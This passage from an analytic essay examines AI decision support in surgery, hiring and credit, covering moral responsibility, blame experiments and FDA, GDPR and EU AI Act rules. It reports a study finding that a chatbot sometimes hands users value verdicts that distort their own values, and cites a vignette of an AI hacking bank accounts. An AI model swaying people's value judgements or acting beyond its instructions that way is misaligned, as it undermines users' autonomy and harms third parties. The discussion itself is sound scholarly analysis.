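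A patient deciding on an operation may be harder to sway than an analyst working on an imaginary farm, because the patient has to live with the result. But a frightened patient who has never thought about the lasting harm may, like most of the analysts, have no firm view to defend.

### Ordinary conversations

Experiments can't show how often this happens when nobody has told an AI to take sides. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of it in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. One thing they looked for was "value judgement distortion", where people make value judgements that don't reflect their own values. For example, someone having trouble with a partner might ask whether the partner is in the wrong, and the chatbot might give a verdict instead of helping the person work out what they care about in a relationship.

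They found a severe potential for this distortion in roughly one in 2,100 conversations. That is rare, but with more than a billion people using AI, it would still add up to a very large number of conversations. Users tended to rate conversations with the potential for distortion more favourably than others, but their ratings were lower than average when there were signs that someone had actually acted on or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs.

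The method has limits, because an AI model classified the conversations and mostly had no information about what people did next. A chatbot can also have the potential to distort someone's values without changing them. And people usually chose to ask the chatbot for a verdict, whereas a patient may not have asked for the decision support their hospital uses.

### Keeping the judgement open

The simplest remedy is to ask people for their view before the software gives one. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could do this or make the best case for each option, much as Miller's evaluative design would. A surgeon could ask how the patient feels about the lasting harm before showing which values of *x* favour the operation.

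Patients may have no settled *x* at that stage, so their first answer should be recorded for comparison with later ones, without committing them to it. If a patient moves from 40 to 70, the surgeon can ask what changed. "I didn't realise I'd still be able to work" is a good answer, but if the patient says "The computer seemed to think I should", the surgeon has reason to start the conversation again.

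Even the tipping point could influence people. KIberblick compares the analysts' behaviour to anchoring, an effect in which the first number or proposal people hear pulls their later judgements towards it. A screen that asks whether a patient would prefer the lasting harm or a 60% chance of full health could pull the patient's answer towards 60%. The surgeon could check for anchoring by starting with a much higher or lower number and working towards 60%. If the patient's answer depends on where the questions started, the patient doesn't yet have a settled *x*.

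The missing experiment would compare the two kinds of output directly. Volunteers could first describe in ordinary words what they care about. Researchers could then randomly assign each person to see the full table of outcomes, only the death rates, an argument for operating or an argument against it. To measure how well each choice matched the person's values, they could use value congruence, which Debrabander and Mertes proposed for judging ranked treatments. If people who saw the full table made choices closer to their values than people who saw an argument did, supporters of the division would have the direct evidence they currently lack.

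Some volunteers would change their values during the experiment, and the researchers would need to know whether they had learned something or just given in. Waiting to see whether the change lasts wouldn't settle this, since the shifts that Teng and colleagues deliberately produced lasted at least two weeks. It would be more informative to show people the best case for the other option and then ask again, because a new value of *x* that they still hold after seeing that case is more likely to be their own.

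## Who is morally responsible for a joint decision

In the surgeon's case with the wrong figures, the screen puts the risk of death at 30% instead of 40%, so it shows a tipping point of 60 when it should show 75. A patient who has thought hard about the lasting harm, and has a settled *x* of 70, chooses the operation and dies. With the right figures, the patient would have declined and had an even chance of being alive and well.

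The mistake was in the causal account, not in the patient's own value judgement. When the family asks whose fault the death was, the surgeon can blame the software, the developers can blame the surgeon who approved the operation, and the hospital can blame both.

### Knowledge and causal contribution

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding a person morally responsible for a harm. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a causal condition and an epistemic condition. The person must have caused or contributed to the harm, and must have understood enough about what was happening and how to prevent it.

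The surgeon clearly meets the causal condition. The developers meet it only if their error changed the decision, which happens only when the patient's *x* is between 60 and 75. With either set of figures, a patient who put *x* at 90 would have had the operation and a patient who put it at 40 would have refused. If the patient who put *x* at 90 dies, the developers have been just as careless, but their carelessness didn't lead to the operation.

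The epistemic condition is harder to apply. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, explain that ignorance excuses people only if they weren't in a position to know better. If someone turns on a light and a freak fault electrocutes a neighbour, they are responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, the surgeon is responsible for operating, and knew that operating could kill, but isn't necessarily responsible for performing an operation that the patient would have refused if the figures had been right.

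A doctor's responsibility for a joint decision depends on what the doctor could have noticed. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) discusses a system that predicted deaths from pneumonia but was never used on patients. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. That was true in the hospital records, but only because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of the low score could have killed them. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a doctor who accepted this score could hardly claim not to have known the risk. Smith and colleagues think the doctor and the developer could share the responsibility.

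The surgeon would have no comparable medical knowledge with which to recognise that a risk of 30% should be 40%. The surgeon could have known that something was wrong if the screen showed that the figures came from much younger patients, but not if the error was hidden in the statistics.

People can also be to blame for their own ignorance. A surgeon who skipped the training on the software, or ignored a notice about a fault in it, would be indirectly responsible for what followed.

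### Fault, explanation and prevention

People use "responsible" to mean several things, and arguments about AI often shift from one meaning to another. It can mean deserving blame for a decision or having to explain and justify it, and Herbert's case showed that these are different. It can also mean having a duty to prevent the next error, which someone can have regardless of who caused the last one.

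Making a decision, explaining it and taking the blame for it can fall to different people. Zeiser (2024) points out in *Owning Decisions* that a manager may take the blame for an employee's decision, and that someone who relied on opaque software may be unable to explain a decision but still deserve blame for being careless. Smith and colleagues similarly distinguish responsibility for past harm from responsibility for preventing future harm. They want software companies to have a forward-looking duty of care to patients, as doctors do, because the companies intend their products to influence treatment.

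Suppose the surgeon finds the error the day after the death, and nobody could have expected the surgeon to find it sooner. The surgeon isn't at fault, but still owes the family an explanation and has to warn colleagues before they use the same figures. If the hospital asked only whether the surgeon was to blame, it could answer "no" and keep using the software.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. The manufacturer or operator of a machine is normally responsible for what it does. But nobody can fully predict how a learning machine will behave, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for its behaviour. Matthias thinks society must either stop using such machines, which is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

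The argument relies on an old principle that people are to blame only for what they can control. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, illustrate it with a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drove carefully and had the car checked regularly, she isn't to blame for the damage. They also separate the two premises that a responsibility gap requires: the machine can't be morally responsible, and in some cases no human can fairly be held responsible either. Nearly all philosophers in the debate accept the first premise, but many dispute the second.

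One reply is that people often take responsibility for things they don't control. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) mention pet owners, who have to compensate others for damage their animals do even when they couldn't have foreseen it. This is a good argument that someone can always be held accountable for a harm and pay for it, but it doesn't show that someone is always at fault, which is what Matthias doubts.

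Smith and colleagues reply more convincingly that the errors of medical AI are "foreseeably unforeseeable". Developers can't predict which outputs will be wrong, but they know that some will be and that busy doctors won't catch them all. Developers choose to sell the software anyway, so they share responsibility for harms they could reasonably have guarded against.

Baum and colleagues describe a case that this reply doesn't cover. Suppose a company builds the least biased hiring system possible, and it treats applicants more fairly than any human recruiter would, but in rare cases it is still biased. If the system wrongs an applicant, there may be nobody at fault, because the developers and the company that uses it have done their best. Medicine has always had such cases, since patients sometimes die after everyone has done everything right.

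A responsibility gap in decision support should at least be smaller than one created by a weapon that picks its own targets, because a person still makes each decision. The surgeon could have refused to operate, but lacked knowledge that Baum and colleagues think software can supply.

### Giving the operator reasons

Baum and colleagues offer two reasons for wanting a person to be responsible for each serious decision. People who can be blamed have an incentive to be careful, and people who have been wronged should be able to demand an apology from someone. Herbert turned April down on the advice of biased hiring software. Her situation differs from that of someone harmed by a natural disaster because people built the system and chose to use it.

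It is often hard to blame the people who contribute to a system for its errors. There are so many of them that it may be impossible to say who caused a particular error, or whether any of them could have foreseen it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Baum and colleagues conclude that a person should usually make the final decision.

To be responsible for a decision, a person must also be in a position to know what they are doing. In Baum and colleagues' version of the case, a trustworthy organisation has accredited the software, so Herbert has good reason to think it is fair. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for discriminating. If the software shows that April's college, hobbies and postcode counted against her, Herbert might notice that the college is historically Black and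 that the postcode is in a mainly Black neighbourhood. He is then in a position to suspect discrimination, and he can fairly be blamed if he rejects her anyway.

Reasons matter most when the software's recommendation differs from the operator's judgement. In another version of the example, Herbert ranks April among the best three candidates and the software doesn't. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without its reasons, Herbert can only guess whose ranking is right. The software would then be useful only when its ranking matched his, which is hardly useful at all, so Baum and colleagues think it should give reasons, as a human adviser would.

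This works well for Herbert because he can recognise a bad reason. It is harder for the surgeon. If the reason for operating is "70% of patients like this one survive" and the number is wrong, the reason doesn't help the surgeon spot the mistake. In the experiments on explanations, people likewise often accepted a wrong answer because the reason given for it sounded good. An explanation can close the gap only if a competent person could use it to find the error in the time available; otherwise, it may make the operator look responsible when they are not.

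### Whose judgement the decision expresses

Zeiser describes a different gap, which can exist even when nothing goes wrong. Susan, a recruiter, wants a balanced team, sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and is wary of workaholics. If she reads all the applications herself, her choice shows what she values. If she follows a ranking without knowing how the software weighs experience against other qualities, her choice partly expresses values she has never endorsed, which Zeiser calls an attributability gap.

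Zeiser thinks the problem would remain even if the software's values happened to match Susan's, because Susan has to know what those values are before she can make its judgement her own. She could do this by inspecting and endorsing the software's values, or by adjusting them to fit hers.

Another solution would be to divide the work, so that the software supplies only information and people make the moral judgement. Zeiser thinks this helps a lot but doesn't completely solve the problem. Suppose software classifies a mole as possibly cancerous. The doctor and patient can still decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. But someone has already decided how much evidence justifies the word "possibly", and a very careful doctor might have decided differently, because how sure people want to be before they act is part of their character too.

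Zeiser accepts that everyone relies on other people's judgements of this kind, for example whenever a doctor reads a study. Attributability is therefore a matter of degree, and how much of it a decision needs depends on the stakes. This seems right. It would be odd to deny that a decision was the surgeon's because a statistician chose how to round the figures, but less odd if the developers had merged "lasting harm" with "alive and well".

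### Blame that lands on the nearest person

Operators sometimes take the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator is easy to identify, and blaming them protects the technology and the company that made it.

Smith and colleagues argue that medical software puts doctors in this position. They quote a consultant at IBM who insisted that Watson for Oncology "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do". If the doctor makes every decision, the doctor seems to be responsible for every bad one. But companies sell such software because it can find things that doctors can't. Doctors are supposed to defer to it because it is better, and also to check it because it might be wrong. They are at fault if they follow a wrong output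 or reject a right one, though they may have no way to tell which is which.

Doctors may have little freedom to ignore the software. A national body may have approved it, the hospital may have paid for it, the insurer may expect the doctor to use it, and the patient may ask for it. Smith and colleagues suggest that the developer, who could have chosen not to sell the product, may be acting more freely than the doctor.

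Smith and colleagues think this problem remains, perhaps to a lesser extent, when software shows only probabilities and makes no recommendation, though supporters of the division of work might hope that this solves it. If the doctor can't see how the software calculated the probabilities and has reason to think they are better than a human estimate, the probabilities guide the decision just as a recommendation would.

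Explanations could make matters worse. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) agree that responsible use of algorithms requires explanations, but worry about those that software produces after reaching a decision. People tend to blame an agent for the reasons it acted on, so software that appears to give its reasons may look like an agent that deserves blame and draw attention away from the company that built it. Explanations can also shift blame onto users and the people a decision affects, by making them seem to have had more control than they did. The dead patient saw the table, understood the tipping point and chose the operation. A hospital could use that to argue that the patient accepted the risk, although the patient had accepted a risk of 30%.

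Baum et al. and Lima et al. disagree less than it seems. When an explanation gives people a real chance to catch an error, it is fair to expect more of them, but an explanation can also appear to give them that chance without doing so.

### Whether shares must add up

Smith and colleagues want doctors, hospitals and developers to share responsibility and to agree on how to divide it before anyone uses the software. The parties would apply agreed criteria to each incident rather than fixed percentages, so a doctor who followed a "glaringly dangerous" recommendation would bear more of the responsibility than one misled by a hidden error. They would also plan how to compensate patients, for example through a shared insurance fund, and focus on learning from mistakes rather than finding one person to punish.

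Bleher and Braun think the usual problem with clinical AI is that too many people could be responsible, rather than no one. If it isn't settled who is responsible, each person may wait for another to act, as bystanders sometimes do in an emergency. On their view, a responsibility gap arises when a hospital manages shared responsibility badly.

Talk of "shares" of responsibility suggests a fixed total, so that a larger share for the developer leaves a smaller one for the surgeon. That is true of compensation, because the payments have to add up to the sum the family is owed.

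Blame for a joint decision doesn't have a fixed total. If the developers knew about the error and hid it, and the surgeon saw that the figures came from much younger patients and ignored this, each did something seriously wrong, and neither is less at fault because of the other. If the total were fixed, a company could reduce its share of the blame just by adding more people to approve each output.

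Duties to prevent the next error don't divide neatly either. The surgeon's duty to report the problem doesn't reduce the developers' duty to fix it. An agreement made before deployment should therefore divide the costs but give each party a complete list of its duties.

### The drone experiment

Faas and colleagues tested how much choice people need to feel responsible. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. In each, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen then showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group.

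In the first nine videos, the AI always left the right action available. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with only one selectable action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions. So the AI could remove most of the options without making people feel less responsible, as long as it left them at least two.

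Accuracy followed the same pattern. In the first nine videos, people given one action made better and faster decisions than everyone else. Cutting the options from six to four or two made no significant difference. The restriction therefore improved safety only when people could do nothing but accept or refuse a single action, and they refused in only about 3% of decisions. Faas and colleagues ask whether requiring a human overseer makes sense at all in such a design.

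The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how people judged the AI. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The results section reports the same for the developer, but a significant overall difference for the AI (*H* = 11.35, *p* < 0.01) and a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions (*p* < 0.02). It is therefore unclear whether people who felt less responsible thought the AI was more responsible instead.

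The main result is also less reassuring in light of the last video, where no choice could have prevented the crash. People with several actions still felt more responsible for it than people with one, so having options seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might therefore leave operators a "pseudo-choice". Their participants also weren't experts, and no real drone crashed.

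A hospital shouldn't conclude that its surgeons are responsible just because they feel responsible. The surgeon who relied on the wrong death rate had two real options and may feel terrible about the death, but that doesn't settle whether the surgeon was at fault.

### Whom observers blame

The family, the newspapers and perhaps a jury will have their own views about who is to blame. Researchers have studied these views by giving people short stories in which something goes wrong and asking them who was responsible.

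In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) had 746 people read about a driver at a junction in bad visibility. An AI assistant warned the driver in some versions and was switched off in others. When there was a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible and the AI 47 points more responsible, on a 200-point scale, if the assistant was on. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate. People gave the AI far more credit when the driver avoided a crash than blame when there was one.

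Oddly, the same people described the AI as a tool. In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues tested a warning system that didn't use AI and found no significant sharing of responsibility. But the driver's rating differed by 17 points depending on whether the system was on, and the follow-up had far fewer participants than the earlier study, so the difference between AI and ordinary tools may be smaller than it looks.

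In a legal study closer to decision support, *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (November 2026), Liu and Li gave 300 adults one of three stories in which a legal decision turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. Participants rated the responsibility of the human reviewer and the AI separately, from 1 to 7.

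| What the AI did | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents, while the human assessed the evidence | 5.56 | 1.99 | 7.55 |
| Recommended a decision, which the human could check, revise or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 | 7.66 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the human mainly looked for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 | 8.63 |

The sums are only a rough guide, because the questions about the human and the AI weren't identical. Still, people didn't seem to be dividing up a fixed amount of responsibility, since the human's rating fell by 1.69 points between the first story and the last while the AI's rose by 2.77.

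Liu and Li stress that the stories changed what the AI did, how much authority the human had and how easily the human could step in, all at once, so the cause of the difference is unclear. But the judgements about the human look reasonable, because a reviewer who can do little more than check the procedure has less control and so probably deserves less blame. In the story about organising documents, which is the closest to the division of work, people held the human mostly responsible.

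How much people blame one party also depends on who else is involved. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes an AI that hacks bank accounts. When the user had only asked it to make money, people blamed the AI more than the user (78 against 45 out of 100). When the user had ordered the hacking, they blamed the user more (87 against 47). Another version added a developer who had skipped the safety tests. People then judged the user less harshly but judged the AI about the same, although nobody had told them that their ratings had to add up to a fixed total. In this version the user had also left the AI unsupervised, which should have made the user look worse.

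This suggests that a surgeon's reputation may depend on whether anyone mentions the AI's developers. If a hospital describes a death as "a decision by the surgeon, using AI", people may blame the surgeon more than if it names the company that developed the AI and the test the company skipped.

None of these studies can show who deserves blame, which Kneer and Christen distinguish from the question of whom people blame. In their experiment, 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants held a human pilot more responsible than an AI pilot, but their average rating of the AI's moral responsibility was above the middle of the scale. Most philosophers think it is a mistake to hold an AI morally responsible, because an AI isn't the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

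Mistakenly blaming the AI could harm people, because it may let off a person who was at fault. Kneer and Christen warn that companies could deliberately encourage this. People also held the commander more responsible for sending an AI pilot than for sending a human one, but less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb. A commander could therefore escape some blame by using an AI pilot.

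### The patient who died

Suppose an inquiry into the patient's death finds that the software's figures came from hospital records, and that the developers hadn't corrected for the surgeons' habit of operating on fitter patients. The surgeon had explained the lasting harm well.

The developers are at fault here. Nobody could have predicted that this patient would die, but the error is a familiar one, and a competent developer should have looked for it. The hospital is also at fault if it installed the software without asking a statistician to check the causal estimates. We therefore don't need to posit a responsibility gap.

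Whether the surgeon is also at fault depends on what the screen showed. If it showed that the figures came from unadjusted records of fitter patients, and this patient was obviously frail, Baum and colleagues' argument applies and the surgeon should have questioned the figures. If it showed only the percentages, blaming the surgeon would make the surgeon a crumple zone. A small-print warning that outputs may contain errors wouldn't change that, because it gives the surgeon no way to find this error.

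The patient isn't at fault in either case. The value judgement was the patient's own, in Zeiser's sense, but the false figures led it to the wrong choice. That is a reason to treat the patient as wronged by the error rather than as having accepted the risk.

The surgeon still has to tell the family what the patient wanted, what the screen showed and why the operation went ahead. Only the developers can explain where the 30% came from, so before buying the software, a hospital should insist that they agree to explain it.

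The inquiry might instead find an error that careful testing would have missed. Then perhaps nobody is at fault, which the family may find hard to accept. The explanations are still due. To prevent a repeat, the developers have to correct the figures, and the hospital has to stop using them until they do. The hospital also has to find the other patients whose *x* was between 60 and 75, and tell those still waiting for the operation that they may want to reconsider.

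## How the law divides responsibility

An inquiry can find the developers at fault for the patient's death without entitling the family to compensation. That depends on the law, which also sets out in advance who has to check the software and who has to explain a decision. Hardly any of these rules mention moral judgement, but several depend on whether a person really made the decision or just approved the software's output. Supporters of dividing the work care about the same distinction.

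### Whether the doctor can check the software

In the United States, some medical software counts as a medical device, and its developer may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support that meets four criteria. The current guide to the exemption is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. The guide isn't binding, but the criteria come from the statute. To be exempt, the software must meet all four:

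1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart monitor's readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

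The fourth criterion is the most relevant to the division of work. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how it works, what data it relies on and how it performed in testing. Knowing the data source would help a surgeon notice figures taken from much younger patients. The software should also point out missing patient information, such as a test result.

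This helps less with the error that killed the patient. The FDA suggests summarising the method, for example as statistical modelling or a meta-analysis of clinical studies. A surgeon who reads "statistical modelling of hospital records" still can't tell how much the selection of fitter patients distorted the death rate. Exempt software doesn't go through the FDA's device review, so the surgeon may be the main check on that rate. The criteria don't require the hospital to have a statistician assess it.

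The criterion also concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether professionals can use the explanation, but software could presumably qualify even if most surgeons never opened its explanation.

The exemption is also limited to software for professionals, and software that supports or gives recommendations to patients is a device. This is awkward for supporters of the division, because a developer who puts the tipping-point question on a screen for patients to use alone could lose the exemption, even though the patient's *x* is the one that matters.

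### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single answer as a device. The law firm Covington points out that this seemed to force developers to list several options even when only one made clinical sense. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that software with a single recommendation still fails the third criterion. The FDA has only chosen not to regulate it, and could reverse that decision. Another law firm, Cooley, therefore goes too far in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* when it concludes that such software can now be exempt.

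Covington notes that the guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate". In the surgeon's case, deciding what is clinically appropriate involves an unstated moral judgement. A developer who doesn't know the patient's *x* can't say that only one option is appropriate, so software that just displays "operate" shouldn't benefit from the new policy.

The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk predictions. In 2022 it said that a risk score for a particular disease failed the third criterion. The new guidance drops that statement and gives examples of what the agency will and won't regulate.

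| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules | The FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicting future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicting a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Estimating the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help plan and discuss it | Predicting death during the operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
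| Recommending a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommending one for acute back pain after an injury |

The lung transplant software is very close to the surgeon's table. But it depends on the FDA's discretion, whereas a prioritised list of treatments can meet the third criterion outright. Supporters of the division would almost reverse this distinction, because a ranked list has somebody's values built in.

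All three examples on the right involve urgency. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for a recommendation. In 2022 it placed this limit under the third criterion. The limit makes more sense under the fourth, which concerns whether the professional can review that basis, but Covington thinks the move makes little practical difference. The FDA still doesn't say how urgent a decision must be for the limit to apply.

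The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion too. It warns that people may over-rely on the software, especially when a decision is urgent. Cooley objects that the agency cites only one article for this, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. That is weak evidence, but the newer experiments on doctors using AI support the concern.

Separate rules for generative AI may follow. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use it. The factors in the paper's framework include how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Software that only sets out consequences should look safer on the first factor than an agent that can order treatment. The agency plans to draft guidance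 over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### When a score is already a decision

European law approaches the same problem through privacy. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions, for instance when the person explicitly consents, come with safeguards such as a right to have a human step in.

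A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and leaving the decision to someone else. The German credit agency SCHUFA relied on this division in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score for how likely she was to repay. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms, kept the weights secret and said its customers made the decisions.

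The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, because SCHUFA, which calculated the score, could have said that it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't have explained a score it didn't understand.

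On paper, SCHUFA and the bank divided the work, with SCHUFA supplying a probability and the bank deciding how much risk to accept. The judgment means that a company can't rely on such a division if the person's contribution rarely changes the result. A surgeon who operates whenever the software shows a lower death rate is in much the same position as the bank, unlike a surgeon whose decisions change with the patient's wishes.

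Supporters still face a difficulty, because they want the surgeon to rely heavily on the software for the probabilities. If a patient puts *x* at 70, the choice depends entirely on whether the tipping point is 60 or 75, so the decision draws strongly on the software, although it draws just as strongly on the patient. The words "draws strongly" don't rule out extending the Court's judgment to a case where a different *x* would reverse the decision, though that would be strange, since the Court was dealing with a score that nearly settled the matter alone.

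The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data the credit check had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

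This is a right to a model explanation. An explanation such as "You would have passed if your income had been €300 a month higher" describes how the software decides and could help someone whose income was recorded wrongly. It doesn't show that a higher income makes people more likely to pay, or why the phone company considers a particular risk too high.

### Oversight and explanation in the AI Act

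The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with an AI's help. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed, to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and override it. The article also names automation bias and requires that they be able to "remain aware" of it. But awareness may not be enough, since even doctors with AI training did worse when some of the AI's advice was wrong.

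Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly answers the complaint that oversight rules leave everything to the operator. The Act sets no minimum time, but an agency that gives a caseworker four minutes per call would struggle to show that it provides the necessary support.

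The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets people ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the right applies even when a human is in the loop, and it adds to GDPR rights.

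For someone like April, rejected on the advice of hiring software, "the main elements" should arguably include what the employer was looking for. That would be closer to the justification she wants than an account of the software alone. But Article 86 covers only systems with certain listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Software like the surgeon's would normally be high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, not because its use is on that list, so the patient's family couldn't rely on Article 86.

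Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for the listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
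| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus kept the Act's general starting date for Article 86, as the amended text of the European Union's *Article 113* confirms. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, an employer could argue that no system triggers the right.

The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies. Deployers now have to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to medical devices where other EU law protects people at least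 as well.

### Who pays for the harm

The AI Act doesn't itself give the dead patient's family compensation, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive might if the company placed the software on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The family would have to prove that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the death, but not that the developers were careless.

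A table that understates the risk of death by ten percentage points looks like a defect, but causation is harder to prove. The error changed the decision only if the patient's *x* was between 60 and 75, so the family would need evidence of what the patient wanted. A note in the hospital's records that the patient had settled on 70 could decide the case. Courts can presume causation when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, but here the difficulty would be establishing a dead person's values.

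The developers couldn't reduce what they owe the family by pointing out that the surgeon also made a mistake. They might be able to recover some of the money from the surgeon or hospital afterwards.

Developers of software that only explains might instead argue that a wrong table of outcomes is just wrong information, and that information by itself isn't a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The developers' defence looks weak, because their software calculated the figures and the directive expressly covers software.

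The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Supporters of the division haven't lost much, because the draft didn't cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only provided information or advice. The theory was that people could trace such harm to the human in the usual way. The surgeon's case shows that this is too optimistic, because the surgeon made the decision but couldn't have found the error.

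### How juries might treat doctors

In the United States, a patient's family might sue the doctor for negligence, and a jury might judge whether the doctor acted reasonably. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor received AI advice on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

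When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who followed it were judged more favourably than doctors who didn't. When it recommended something unusual, doctors who rejected it and gave standard care got no similar protection. So a doctor worried about being sued has some reason to follow the AI.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found similar pressure in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality on a scan.

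| What the radiologist missed | Sided with the patient if the AI missed it too | Sided with the patient if the AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each case. An AI that finds an abnormality gives the radiologist a reason to look again, so some extra blame is fair. That reason is weaker if the AI often raises false alarms, and participants were more lenient in the brain bleed case when they learned how often its alarms were false. A hospital defending a doctor would want that figure.

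Real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. Both studies also used an AI that gave an answer. A table of consequences gives the surgeon no answer to accept or reject, which might reduce the pressure to agree. But a lawyer could point to the table and ask why the surgeon didn't choose the option with the lower death rate. The surgeon's best answer would be a record of what the patient wanted.

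### Wrong facts and bad value judgements

The rules differ in whom they make answer for a wrong causal account and for a bad value judgement.

| Rule | Wrong causal account | Bad value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | In practice the doctor, who is supposed to review the basis | Nobody in particular, because the criteria don't ask what a ranking values |
| GDPR | Whoever makes the automated decision, including a scoring company whose customers draw strongly on its score | The same party, but mainly by explaining the decision and letting people contest it |
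| AI Act | The provider for the design, and the deployer for oversight and monitoring | The deployer, if it has to explain the main elements of the decision |
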